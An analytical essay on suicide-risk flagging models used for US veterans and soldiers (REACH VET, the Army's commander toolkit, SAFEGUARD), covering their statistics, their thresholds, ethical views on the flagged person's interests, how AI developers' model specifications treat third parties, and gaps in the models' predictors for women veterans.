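# Aligning risk-flagging models when the person flagged is not the user

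## The flagged person, the user and the institution

A risk-flagging model is a statistical model that scores people on their risk of a future bad outcome and marks some of them for attention. Hospitals, armies, schools and child-welfare agencies apply such models to records they already hold. Unlike most consumer health software, these models usually show their results to someone other than the person scored. Someone whose watch warns of an irregular heartbeat can see a doctor, wait a week or decide the watch is wrong. With a risk-flagging model, a clinician or commander receives the warning, and the person it concerns may learn of it late or never.

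Each flag involves three parties. The flagged person is the one the model marks, even if the mark is wrong or the person doesn't know about it. The user, or recipient, is whoever sees the flag and may act on it. The deploying institution commissions the model, sets its purpose and controls its data. The user normally works for the institution: a doctor at a veterans' hospital is a federal employee, and a company commander is an Army officer. The flagged person's position varies more. A patient can turn down an offer of extra care, but a soldier cannot easily walk away from a commander who assigns duties, approves leave and has a say in promotion. The same information therefore carries higher stakes when a commander sees it.

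### Suicide figures and the programs that respond to them

Some of the best-documented programs of this kind are American and concern suicide among veterans and soldiers. In its annual report, released in autumn 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) counted 6,488 veteran suicides in 2024, or 17.7 a day (Slayton, 2026, *Suicide rate among military veterans sees little change, VA data shows*). That is fewer than the 6,662 counted for 2023, but later revisions could erase the decline. VA had first put the 2023 figure at 6,398 and added 264 deaths as more information came in. A revision of the same size would raise the 2024 count to 6,752, above the 2023 count.

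Kime (2026), in *Veteran suicides declined in 2024 for second straight year*, reported a 2024 suicide rate of 36.4 per 100,000 veterans, against 16.4 in the general population. Veterans are not a representative sample of the country, so the raw ratio of more than two to one is a poor measure of how military service itself affects risk. RAND's *Suicide Among Veterans* notes that VA adjusts for population differences when it compares veterans with other adults over time. Slayton also reports that the rate fell by 4.8% among veterans enrolled in VA health care and rose by 3.7% among those who were not, but the two groups differ in too many other ways to credit VA's programs. A model that runs on VA health records also cannot reach many of the veterans who die by suicide. According to the Louisiana Department of Veterans Affairs' *LDVA Shares VA National Veteran Suicide Prevention Annual Report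 Findings*, 61% of those who died by suicide in 2023 had received no VA health care in the preceding year.

For people still in uniform, the Department of War's *Calendar Year 2024 Annual Report on Suicide in the Military* (2026) gives 471 deaths by suicide in 2024, a rate of 23.2 per 100,000, down from 531 deaths and a rate of 26.0 the year before. The active-duty force accounted for 302 of the 471, and the active-duty Army for 133. The drop in the active-duty rate was larger than chance would readily explain, though the department calls it too early to speak of a turn, since that rate rose over the whole period from 2011 to 2024. Once its statisticians adjust for age and sex, active-duty rates come out close to those of the US population in most years. (Veterans and service members in crisis can reach the Veterans Crisis Line in the United States at any hour by dialing 988 and pressing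 1.)

VA launched REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) in April 2017. Every month its model scans the health records of veterans in VA care and flags the 0.1% with the highest predicted suicide risk so that clinicians can offer them more support (Government Executive, *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*). A rebuilt version, REACH VET 2.0, followed in 2025 (*Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, 2025). Its developers worked with data on more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*).

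The Army's Commander's Risk Reduction Toolkit, which reached the whole active-duty force in 2020, is a dashboard and produces no clinical score. It shows a commander one soldier's risk factors, with entries ranging from the last weapons qualification to debt problems or a recent divorce, according to Army Times' *This new tool for commanders aims to ID risky soldier behaviors*. It is a borderline case of a risk-flagging model because the commander does the flagging. But as with REACH VET, an institution gathers records about a person and shows the result to someone else.

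SAFEGUARD is a set of controlled trials that the Uniformed Services University, the military's medical school, began with soldiers in January 2026. Health.mil's *Suicide prevention initiative SAFEGUARD intends to ‘connect warfighters with skills and support’* describes three components: a skills class for soldiers arriving at their first posting, an online group program for soldiers with high predicted risk, and six months of telehealth case management for soldiers who have had inpatient psychiatric care. Its models come from a long-running research project that joined more than 50 Army and defense data systems with the records of every soldier on active duty from 2004 to 2019.

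### The path of a flag

A flag passes through six stages: records, score, threshold, recipient, action and lasting record. Someone makes a choice at each stage, and REACH VET illustrates most of these choices clearly.

The model uses data from electronic health records. VA's researchers began with 381 variables. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor of health care policy whom VA brought in to refine the model, cut them to 61, including recent suicide attempts, certain prescriptions, emergency visits and diagnoses such as depression. He used a lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the size of each variable's weight and so drives the weights of weak predictors to zero. Kessler told Government Executive that accuracy rises with the number of variables up to a point, then flattens and eventually declines. A model with too many variables starts to fit chance patterns in old data. The model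 produces a score for each patient, which has no effect unless someone acts on it.

REACH VET sets the threshold for a flag as a share of each hospital's patients, according to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*. The number of flags therefore depends on how many patients a hospital has. A facility with 40,000 patients gets about 40 names each month, even when more of them than usual are doing badly. A veteran flagged at one hospital might also go unflagged with the same score at another where more of the patients are seriously ill.

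A coordinator at each facility receives the names through a dashboard and passes them to the clinicians who treat those veterans. Clinicians are supposed to evaluate each veteran's risk, decide on suitable treatment and contact the veteran to discuss it, according to GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review by the audit office of Congress. Matthew Miller, who directed suicide prevention at VA, said the conversation has no script but would begin roughly with the words "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide". The veteran learns of the flag only after the coordinator and clinician do. Coordinators and clinicians must also document the contact in the veteran's health record, where the entry remains after that month and other clinicians can read it.

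Unlike REACH VET, the Army's toolkit does not combine its data into a score with a cut-off. The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2021-10 (Commander's Risk Reduction Toolkit)* (2021) provides for 26 data sources and 40 risk factors, and gives company and battalion leaders access to individual soldiers' data. The required sources include medical, disciplinary and financial records, such as pharmacy transactions, drug and alcohol files, police reports, military justice cases, pay and government travel card data. Leaders "draw their own conclusions" about a soldier's risk, according to From the Green Notebook's *Risk, Data, and Leader Presence* (2025). The threshold therefore depends on each commander's judgment and may differ between companies, so nobody can audit it the way a statistician can audit REACH VET's cut-off.

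In SAFEGUARD's online program, being flagged can lead to a place in a trial. MedPath's *SAFEGUARD Life Force Study*, a copy of the trial's registration, gives a recruitment target of 2,400 and limits the training to consenting soldiers whose predicted risk is among the highest. These soldiers therefore consent before the intervention, unlike people flagged by REACH VET's monthly scan or the commander's dashboard.

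### Base rates, thresholds and errors

Arguments about these programs depend on a few statistical terms, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a health system has 10,000 patients, 20 of whom will have the predicted outcome within a year. A model ranks all the patients by risk, and the system flags the top 100. Five of the 20 are among those flagged.

- The base rate is how common the outcome is in the whole scored population over a stated period: 20 in 10,000, or 0.2% a year.
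- The threshold is the score, or the share of the population, above which the system flags a person: in this case the top 1%.
- Sensitivity is the share of people who have the outcome whom the model flagged beforehand: 5 of 20, or 25%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome: 5 of 100, or 5%.
- A false positive is a flagged person who does not have the outcome in the stated period. There are 95 of them.
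- Risk concentration is how much of the outcome falls within the highest-scored group. The top 1% of patients holds 25% of the cases, 25 times its share.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the system flagged the top 1,000 patients and caught 12 of the 20, sensitivity would rise to 60%, but PPV would drop to 1.2% and there would be 988 false positives.

Calibration is a separate property. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the outcome occurs. Five of the 100 flagged patients had the outcome, so if the model gave them an average risk of 5%, it was well calibrated for that group. If it had given them an average of 50% and kept everyone in the same order, the figures in the list above would be unchanged, but a clinician who saw the probabilities would greatly overestimate the risk. Calibration matters most when the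 recipient sees a probability, while a coordinator who gets only a list of names depends on the ranking.

When a model flags a fixed share of people, a low base rate limits its PPV, however accurate the model is. At 23.2 suicide deaths per 100,000 service members a year, a model that flagged 1% of the force and missed none of those deaths would have a PPV of about 2.3%, since 1,000 flags would cover some 23 deaths. The low base rate also limits what a recipient of flags can learn from experience. In a company of 120 soldiers, the active-duty Army's 2024 rate of 29.8 per 100,000 amounts to one death by suicide in about 28 years. Hardly any company commander will hold the post long enough to find out whether they read the dashboard correctly.

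A model can also identify a group at very high risk and still miss most suicides. In the early model from which REACH VET grew, the top 0.1% of patients died by suicide at 30 times the overall rate, but they accounted for only about 3% of all suicide deaths. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the deployed model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths. SAFEGUARD's researchers work with a much larger share of people and a more common outcome, suicide attempts. The quarter of soldiers with the highest scores accounted for about 70% of the attempts in the six months after a routine health assessment.

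### Serving the user and failing the flagged person

In AI research, alignment usually means that a system does what its users or developers intend. Applied to a risk-flagging model, that standard leaves out the person flagged, who has the most to lose. Suppose a commander choosing soldiers for a deployment wants to avoid trouble. An accurate display of debts, medical visits and old offenses helps the commander decide to leave one soldier behind. The software has done what its user wanted, and the unit may be readier as a result. But the soldier has lost the deployment and may never learn why. Better data would not fix this, because a more accurate display would help the commander screen out soldiers more efficiently.

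The Army's descriptions of the toolkit are consistent with using it both to help soldiers and to sort them. The directive refers to making sure that soldiers get the assistance they need. U.S. Army's *Army publishes guidance on the use of the Commander's Risk Reduction Toolkit* (2021) presents the toolkit as a response to senior leaders' concerns about "undesirable risk behaviors", and Dickstein (2020), in *New Army computer tool will give commanders detailed risk assessments*, reported that it would help commanders gauge issues affecting combat readiness. An Army official quoted by Joint Base San Antonio said the toolkit was "not intended to evaluate Soldiers", but also that its data could help identify strong performers. It is hard to see how a commander could identify strong performers without evaluating soldiers to some extent.

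The parties' interests often coincide. A soldier who gets effective help stays alive, the commander keeps a member of the unit and the Army avoids a loss. James Naifeh, a psychologist on the SAFEGUARD team, draws roughly this connection between the trials and readiness. At VA, the user's interests are even closer to the flagged person's, because the user is a clinician with a professional duty to the patient. But the institution still decides how many veterans to flag, and some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to reach veterans who did not respond. The parties' interests diverge when the easiest or safest course for the user, such as taking someone off a duty, would not help the person flagged.

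Soldiers seem to expect that conflict. Naifeh told Health.mil that soldiers are less likely to report suicidal thoughts when the Army may see their answers than when the answers are anonymous or confidential, and that this is one reason SAFEGUARD relies on administrative records. The model can use those records to estimate a risk that a soldier chose not to disclose. That may save a life, but it also bypasses a decision the soldier may have had good reasons to make. Whether this serves the soldier depends on who receives the estimate and what they are free to do with it.

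## Competing answers to whose interests should count

A doctor's or commander's freedom to act on a flag should depend on whose interests the flag is meant to serve. There are roughly four views on whose interests those should be. The first prioritizes the flagged person's welfare and allows the flag to lead only to care. The second prioritizes the flagged person's choices, so nobody may score them without permission. The third, which armies, schools and agencies often hold, also counts the institution's own mission. The fourth adds up the benefits and harms to everyone, including people who will die if no one flags them. Few people hold any of these views in pure form.

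### Care as the only permitted use

The first answer comes from medical ethics. A patient tells a doctor about drinking, debts or sleepless nights because the doctor will use the information to treat the patient. If a hospital later builds a score from the same records, it should use the score only for the patient's care. The score may lead to a phone call or an appointment, but not to anything the patient would regard as a penalty.

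The best argument for this view is that it limits the damage from errors. Suicide is so rare that nearly everyone a model flags is a false positive. When the only consequence is an offer of care, a false positive usually means an awkward conversation for the veteran and some lost time for a clinician. The same mistake does far more harm if the person flagged can also lose a job because of it.

Someone other than the flagged person may decide what is good for them. A clinician who believes a patient is in danger can, in the extreme case, arrange involuntary hospitalization for the patient's own sake. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* (McKernan, Clayton and Walsh, 2018) describes this as the point where preserving life conflicts directly with the patient's liberty. Because involuntary hospitalization is a form of care, a rule that limits flags to care does not prevent it.

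The rule of putting the flagged person first also fits suicide prevention, where that person is the one in danger, better than it fits child welfare. A child-welfare agency scores a family because a child may be in danger. The adults it investigates may have interests opposed to the child's, so putting the adults first would defeat the purpose of the screening.

### Permission before scoring

The second answer extends the medical tradition of informed consent from treatment to prediction. The best argument for it is that a competent adult can refuse even life-saving treatment, so it would be odd if they had no say over whether a hospital searches their records for signs that they need treatment. This argument is particularly strong when a model estimates something that a person has chosen not to disclose.

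One objection to requiring consent is that suicide is irreversible, even though the crisis behind it is often temporary. Someone who would refuse all contact in their worst week may be glad of it a month later. People who decline scoring may also include some of those at highest risk, and a system that requires everyone's consent will miss people who never respond to the request. A possible reply is to ask patients for consent early, while they are well.

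McKernan and her colleagues at Vanderbilt University proposed something close to this in 2018, the year after REACH VET began. Their fields were psychiatry, law, bioethics and medical informatics, and their research included building suicide models. They wanted hospitals to use such models and thought ignoring a chance to prevent suicide would be wrong. They asked how to do this with the least intrusion on liberty and grouped their recommendations under communication, consent and controls.

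On communication, they called for public discussion before health systems adopt these models widely. It would include people with a history of suicidality, families bereaved by suicide, and caregivers. Clinicians would also need help discussing flags with patients, since many patients and some clinicians find risk figures hard to interpret.

Their proposals on consent were more demanding. Hospitals would tell patients and clinicians that the model can be wrong, that it reads sensitive material such as psychiatric notes, and that it may prompt an intervention no clinician initiated. Consent forms would expire, and patients would sign a new one each year as the technology changes. Anyone with the capacity to decide could opt out of monitoring, even if that made the system more complicated to run.

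McKernan and colleagues ask for both signed consent and a right to opt out, but they don't fully settle how the two fit together. If a patient never returns the form, the hospital could score that patient under an opt-out rule but not under a rule requiring signed consent. They also leave open how and when to ask patients.

The rest of their scheme consists of controls. A panel from several specialties would oversee the model, and the hospital would adopt a standard for what share of at-risk patients to monitor. Clinicians could switch monitoring on or off for a patient if they gave a reason, and could correct a patient's classification. The hospital would log successes and failures for as long as it used the model, since a software update or data fault can cause the model to label people as high-risk by mistake. The paper also points out that the top 1% of patients in a large hospital system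 is thousands of people, and that hospitals had no routine for responding to so many alerts.

One passage in McKernan and colleagues' paper is in tension with the opt-out. Clinicians may already breach confidentiality to protect a patient in imminent danger, and some writers call danger imminent if a clinician could reasonably foresee it. McKernan and colleagues suggest that if a model's predictions became reliable enough, a high score might itself count as foreseeable risk. A hospital would then have grounds to act on the score whatever the patient preferred.

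The evidence in 2018 did not support giving a score that much weight. The paper cites models with more than 90% accuracy and more than 80% precision (also called PPV), but those figures came from case-control studies. Such studies compare people who had the outcome with a chosen group who did not, so the outcome can be far more common in the study data than among a clinic's patients. The paper warns that the results may not carry over.

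The paper's recommendations also assume a hospital. They mention a clinician, the patient, a relative or the police as possible recipients of an alert, but not an employer. A hospital patient who opts out can expect to keep their job, but a soldier who opts out of an Army model might reasonably worry about who would notice. The paper's closing example of success, the prevention of gun violence in Chicago, fits poorly with the rest of its argument because police predict crime mainly to protect the public, and the people they score are not their patients.

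### The institution's mission and dual loyalty

An army has reasons to look at risk that a hospital lacks. Soldiers depend on one another on patrol, in aircraft and around heavy equipment, and a commander answers for all of them. If one member of a crew can't do the job, the others may be harmed. They have interests too, and the commander is often the only person who can protect them. Soldiers also accept limits on their freedom when they enlist that patients don't accept when they visit a clinic. This is the best case for the third answer, and the Army relies on it when it refers to combat readiness in its account of its toolkit.

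Military doctors have long faced dual loyalty, a professional's conflict between duty to the person in front of them and duty to an employer or state. Military psychiatry is a standard example. From the First World War onward, armies treated exhausted soldiers quickly and close to the front, expecting them to rejoin their units. Doctors could defend the practice as good for the soldiers, who avoided being labeled as ill. But it also gave commanders their men back and returned the soldiers to the danger that had exhausted them.

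Writers on military medicine disagree about how to resolve such conflicts. The World Medical Association holds that medical ethics in armed conflict is identical to medical ethics in peacetime, so the patient's claims on the doctor stay the same. Michael Gross, a political scientist, argued in his 2006 book *Bioethics and Armed Conflict* that military necessity changes what soldiers can claim as patients.

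This conflict also arises in risk-flagging models. A military doctor faces it one patient at a time and has some room to respond. The doctor can warn a soldier, before the soldier says anything, about what may not stay private, or can tell a commander that someone needs lighter duties without giving the reason. A model's designers settle the conflict for everyone at once when they choose which records to use and who will see the results.

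The Army's toolkit shows how this conflict arises. Many of its pharmacy and drug and alcohol entries began with a soldier seeking treatment, but the design doesn't call for a clinician to decide in each soldier's case whether a commander should see those entries. REACH VET reduces the conflict by sending its flags to clinicians.

Counting the mission is a problem because almost anything can fall under it, including protecting a crew from a real danger, a smooth deployment, or a commander's wish to avoid questions after a death. The institution decides which of these matter, and it has a stake in the decision. Counting the mission may also undermine it. The SAFEGUARD psychologist James Naifeh noted that soldiers are already less willing to report suicidal thoughts when the Army may see their answers. If they think a clinic visit will count against them, some will stay away, and the Army will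 have less healthy soldiers and worse data. How much flags damage careers is an empirical question.

### Adding up everyone's welfare

The fourth answer is utilitarian, and public health planners often reason similarly. Its best argument is that any approach that looks only at how a program treats flagged people leaves out the deaths of people the program misses. Veterans who receive an unwelcome call can complain about it, but those who die because the threshold was too strict cannot, and nobody can say afterward which deaths a looser threshold would have prevented.

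The first two answers leave open how many people a hospital should flag. A hospital could satisfy both by flagging one patient a year, as long as it asked permission first and used the flag only for care. Adding up welfare does determine a number, at least in principle.

The hospital needs to know how many deaths a flag prevents and how much harm a mistaken flag does. McKernan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew much about how often people flagged by mistake are harmed, or how badly. Without those figures, an analyst can reach almost any conclusion by choosing the assumptions, and methods such as net benefit only make those assumptions explicit.

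Better figures would not remove the deeper objection that a total leaves out who is harmed. If ending the careers of a few hundred soldiers who were never in danger prevented one death, someone might defend the trade on the total alone, but those soldiers could fairly object that nobody had asked them. A utilitarian can reply that secret or punitive flags frighten people away from care, so confidentiality may save more lives over time. That may well be right, but the soldiers' protection would then depend on a forecast of other people's behavior.

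### What AI developers have written about affected third parties

Companies that build language models face the same question, even if they never intended to build a suicide model. A commander could give a chatbot a soldier's records and ask whether to worry. The commander is the user, and the soldier gives no instructions. The leading developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these are relevant to how a model should treat the soldier.

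Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Principals include the businesses that build on the model and their users. The document distinguishes them from those whose interests the model should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. Under this distinction, the model should consider the soldier's welfare without treating the soldier's wishes as instructions.

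It is harder to say how much that welfare counts. Askell and colleagues rank being "broadly ethical" above being helpful to users, so a commander's request does not automatically take priority. They also ask the model to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". Someone else's career is not part of the commander's own life, but it may be within the commander's purview, so the phrase does not settle such a case.

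The document also covers only Anthropic's general-access models and states that some models for specialized uses do not fully fit it. The online version of the preface to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* still had this limit in late November 2026. A company building a dedicated risk tool for an army could not assume that the same rules applied.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among the company's aims, alongside serving the needs of users and developers. OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the change because models need to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

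OpenAI's revised Model Spec arranges its rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, support for people's agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, and minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. A lost promotion is a foreseeable consequence of telling a commander that a soldier looks unstable. Still, OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and the intent that directs the model's work comes from the company, developers, and users.

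How much a flagged person's interests count depends largely on which protections a user can switch off. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. The top level, which users cannot override, now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information or breaking the law. This could help a soldier whose medical records are entered into a chat.

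But OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the top level to the user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. If harm to the soldier counts as a side effect of the commander's request, the commander could waive that protection. Mowshowitz regretted the move, though he relayed the view that it changes little in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

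Neither company tells its models to act as utilitarians. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October revision, describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. Together, the documents come closest to a mixture in which the user directs the work and the affected person has some protection against harm but no right to refuse.

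Some alignment researchers would give affected people a larger role. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues proposed borrowing from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that a system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. For an Army model, soldiers would then help write the rules about who sees a score, but no soldier could veto a particular flag. However, soldiers and commanders do not negotiate as equals. Somebody has to decide how much each group's view counts, and in an army that will probably be someone senior.

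### A sergeant before a promotion board

In a hypothetical case, a model built on Army records places a sergeant in the top quarter of soldiers by predicted risk of a suicide attempt. The sergeant has reported no symptoms and goes before a promotion board next month.

If the quarter of soldiers with the highest scores accounts for about 70% of suicide attempts, as in SAFEGUARD's research, those soldiers attempt suicide at about seven times the rate of the rest. That justifies some concern, but attempts are rare, and most of these soldiers will not make one. The score also does not measure whether the sergeant can lead.

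A clinician who puts the sergeant's welfare first would call soon and in private, without waiting for the board, because the risk may be urgent. Neither the board nor the commander would hear about the call. If the clinician thought a more stressful job was a bad idea just now, they could tell the sergeant, but a care-only rule would bar them from telling the people making the decision.

Someone who prioritizes choice would first ask whether the sergeant ever agreed to the scoring. Without that agreement, there should be no score and therefore no call. Consent signed three years ago would have expired under McKernan and colleagues' yearly renewal. If the consent is current and covers care, the call goes ahead, and the sergeant may ask to postpone the conversation until after the board.

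The Army's mission may give the commander a claim to see the sergeant's score. The claim would be strong if the sergeant were about to take on work where a lapse could kill others and there were some sign of trouble at work, but it is weak on these facts. The model predicts suicide attempts, not poor leadership, and a board that turned down everyone in the top quarter would reject many good sergeants. An officer who cared only about readiness would therefore have reason to keep the score from the board. It is less clear whether the commander should have the score to keep an eye on the sergeant, and officers could reasonably disagree.

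A utilitarian would set a policy for all soldiers with similar scores instead of judging this one case. A private call has little downside and might save a life, so the policy would probably include one, with or without the soldier's prior permission. The case for telling commanders would depend on whether their attention would prevent more suicide attempts than the loss of trust would cause.

All four approaches can support a private offer of help, provided the sergeant has agreed to the scoring, and none gives the board a good reason to see the score. They differ more if the sergeant answers the call, says nothing is wrong and asks the clinician not to ring again. A clinician guided by respect for choice would stop there. One guided by welfare might try once more after the board, and would override the refusal only on evidence of immediate danger. A high score with no symptoms is not such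 evidence. A commander thinking of the unit may want to know that the sergeant refused, and the refusal would then count against the sergeant.

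## What the model predicts and who is missed

The sergeant's score estimated the risk of a suicide attempt. REACH VET's developers chose a rarer outcome, death by suicide within the next 30 days. That choice and the records the model uses determine which veterans get a call.

### From 381 variables to 61

VA researchers first had to show that they could use health records to identify a small group of patients at unusually high risk of suicide. In *Predictive modeling and concentration of the risk of suicide*, McCarthy, Bossarte and colleagues (2015) used monthly records from October 2008 to September 2011. They included every patient who died by suicide and a 1% sample of those who survived the month. They fitted a logistic regression with 381 variables to one part of the data and tested it on another.

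A logistic regression gives each variable a weight and adds up the weights that apply to a patient. The sum is the logarithm of the odds of the outcome, so a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds and a weight of zero has no effect. Sampling only 1% of survivors makes suicide about 100 times as common in the data as among patients. The ranking of patients stays the same, but analysts have to correct for the sampling before reading the model's probabilities as real risks.

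Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a practical suicide risk prediction model for targeting high-risk patients*, reduced the number of variables by penalizing large weights. They had 6,360 suicide deaths and about 2.1 million records of living patients. An ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the observed outcomes most likely. A penalized regression of the kind VA used minimizes

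−log-likelihood + λ[α Σ|β| + (1 − α)/2 Σβ²]

where β stands for the weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty and α divides it between two parts. The part with absolute values is the lasso, which removes weak variables. The squared part shrinks weights without removing them and tends to share weight among variables that carry similar information, such as two counts of emergency visits. Statisticians call the combination an elastic net. According to VA's John McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, the elastic net determined which variables stayed, while tenfold cross-validation determined how many. In cross-validation, analysts fit a model on nine-tenths of the data, test it on the remaining tenth and repeat until each tenth has served as the test.

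The resulting 61-variable model identified about as many suicides as the original. Kessler and colleagues also tried more flexible machine-learning methods. The best of these placed 10.7% of suicides in the top 1% of patients by predicted risk, but the methods performed similarly, and VA adopted the penalized regression.

Slides from the Veterans Health Administration (2017), VA's health care arm, list the model's weights. Being male adds 0.456, which multiplies the predicted odds of suicide by about 1.6. White race adds 0.584 and nonwhite race subtracts 0.118, so a white patient's predicted odds are about twice those of a nonwhite patient with otherwise identical records. The model also counts suicide attempts over the past month, six months and 18 months. If an attempt in the past month counts in all three periods, as the labels suggest, it triples the predicted odds. A woman who attempted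 suicide last month would then rank above a man with the same records except for the attempt.

These weights are a poor guide to causes. Homelessness has a negative weight, even though the flagged patients used homelessness services more than average, probably because homeless veterans often have diagnoses and emergency visits that have already raised their scores. VA told its staff that the strategy's value lay "in identifying individuals at risk, not in identifying risk factors".

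### What the choice of outcome changes

The Veterans Health Administration's slides also show what happened to the 5,970 patients in the top 0.1% during the month after scoring.

| Outcome in the following month | Rate compared with all VA patients | Share of all cases found in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 33 times | 3.3% |
| Suicide attempt | 167 times | 16.7% |
| Days in psychiatric hospital care | 113 times | 11.3% |
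| Death from other external causes | 9 times | 0.9% |
| Any death other than suicide | 1.9 times | 0.2% |

A model trained to predict deaths was much better at finding people who would attempt suicide than people who would die by it. Past attempts and psychiatric admissions have large weights in the model, and people who have had either are more likely to have another. Many people who die by suicide have less in their records.

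Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, argue for predicting suicide attempts and deaths together. In their data the combined outcome occurred at a rate of 474 per 100,000 VA patients a year, about 12 times the rate for deaths alone, so a model has far more cases to learn from. They also consider predicting both more ethical, because an attempt can bring lasting stigma, long medical care and harm to relatives, and it raises the person's later risk of dying by suicide.

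The drawback is that more than nine in ten of those events are attempts, so people who die without an earlier attempt would have little influence on such a model. The model would probably also flag more women, even with the same variables, because women in the United States attempt suicide more often than men, although men die by suicide more often.

Predicting psychiatric admission would select yet another group. Admission depends on a patient's condition, but also on whether the patient sought help, whether a clinician thought a hospital stay was necessary and whether a bed was free. A veteran who avoids doctors may be in danger and still have a low predicted chance of admission.

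Restricting the model to certain patients also changes whom it finds. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* covered 391,018 short psychiatric stays in VA hospitals, 771 of which were followed by suicide within a year of discharge. The 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 22.4% to 32.2% of the deaths, depending on the period. Kessler told Government Executive that, with the same money and effort, VA could reach three times as many of the people who die if it applied such a model to recently hospitalized veterans. But the model would not flag veterans who had not been in a psychiatric hospital.

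Questionnaires and clinical judgment also miss many people. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides occurred among VA patients who had screened negative for suicidal thoughts. When VA first examined the top 0.1%, clinicians had already identified only 30% of those patients as high risk from signs and symptoms. *SAFEGUARD* (Nassif, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one Army study, 95% of suicide attempts involved soldiers who had not reported suicidal thoughts or behavior at a health assessment in the previous six months.

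### Women veterans and the missing variables

In March 2024 the nonprofit Disabled American Veterans criticized REACH VET for using retired servicemen as its baseline and for leaving out military sexual trauma, VA's term for sexual assault or harassment during military service. Two months later the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom that covers women's issues, published an investigation that also appeared as The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024). It found that the model raised scores for veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but had no comparable term for any group of women. The model also omitted intimate partner violence. Researchers have linked both military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence to higher suicide risk among women veterans.

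Among veterans who use VA care, 32.4% of women and 1.9% of men report military sexual trauma when a provider asks, according to *Predictors of non‐fatal suicide attempts among Veterans Health Administration* (Hein, 2024). The suicide rate among women veterans was still lower than among men, but it rose by 24% between 2020 and 2021, compared with 6.3% for men. A one-year change in a small group can be misleading, but The War Horse's *As more women veterans die by suicide, VA lacks support* reported that the women's rate had nearly doubled over two decades.

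Matthew Miller, VA's suicide prevention director, told the Fuller Project that VA had considered military sexual trauma but left it out of the model because it was not among the most powerful predictors. He said divorce and widowhood predicted suicide among men but not among women. In Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024), a VA spokesperson denied that the model prioritized men but confirmed that being male had a positive value. The spokesperson also said VA had tested whether the model estimated risk fairly across demographic groups.

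Even if Miller was right about predictive power, that doesn't show that the model worked well for women. Sexual trauma can lead to depression, psychiatric visits and suicide attempts, all of which were already in the model. A penalized regression may give the trauma itself no weight, since it adds little new information. The regression also selects variables by how much they improve prediction across all patients. Women are about a tenth of VA's patients, so a variable that matters mainly for them improves the overall fit very little. Incomplete records of the trauma reduce that improvement further. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans raised this problem with VA's reasoning. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* cites anonymous surveys suggesting that more than two in three women may have experienced such trauma.

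The terms for divorced and widowed men seem to have mattered less than the term for being male, though they attracted much of the attention. VA's slides list three interaction terms, which apply only when two characteristics occur together. None has a weight above 0.09, so each adds at most about 9% to the odds.

The weights and missing variables don't show how many women the model missed. Measuring that would require comparing the women it flagged with the women who later died by or attempted suicide. VA declined to give data on flagged veterans to the Fuller Project without a formal records request. VA's slides describe the flagged group as more male than the average patient, but an accurate model would also flag men at a higher rate, since men die by suicide more often.

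REACH VET's fixed quota makes the dispute harder to resolve, because flagging more women means flagging fewer men unless VA raises the total. Someone who cares only about how many of the veterans who die were flagged might reject a change that adds women at lower predicted risk than the men they replace. Joy Ilem of Disabled American Veterans argued for an approach more tailored to women, noting that VA's own researchers had found different risk factors for women and men.

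In September 2024 Senator Jon Tester, then chair of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would have required VA to include "risk factors weighted for women". The bill gave VA 60 days after enactment to do so, according to Army Times' *Senator seeks to overhaul VA suicide prevention algorithm favoring men* (2024). By then, VA was considering both kinds of violence as variables, along with pregnancy and conditions such as endometriosis.

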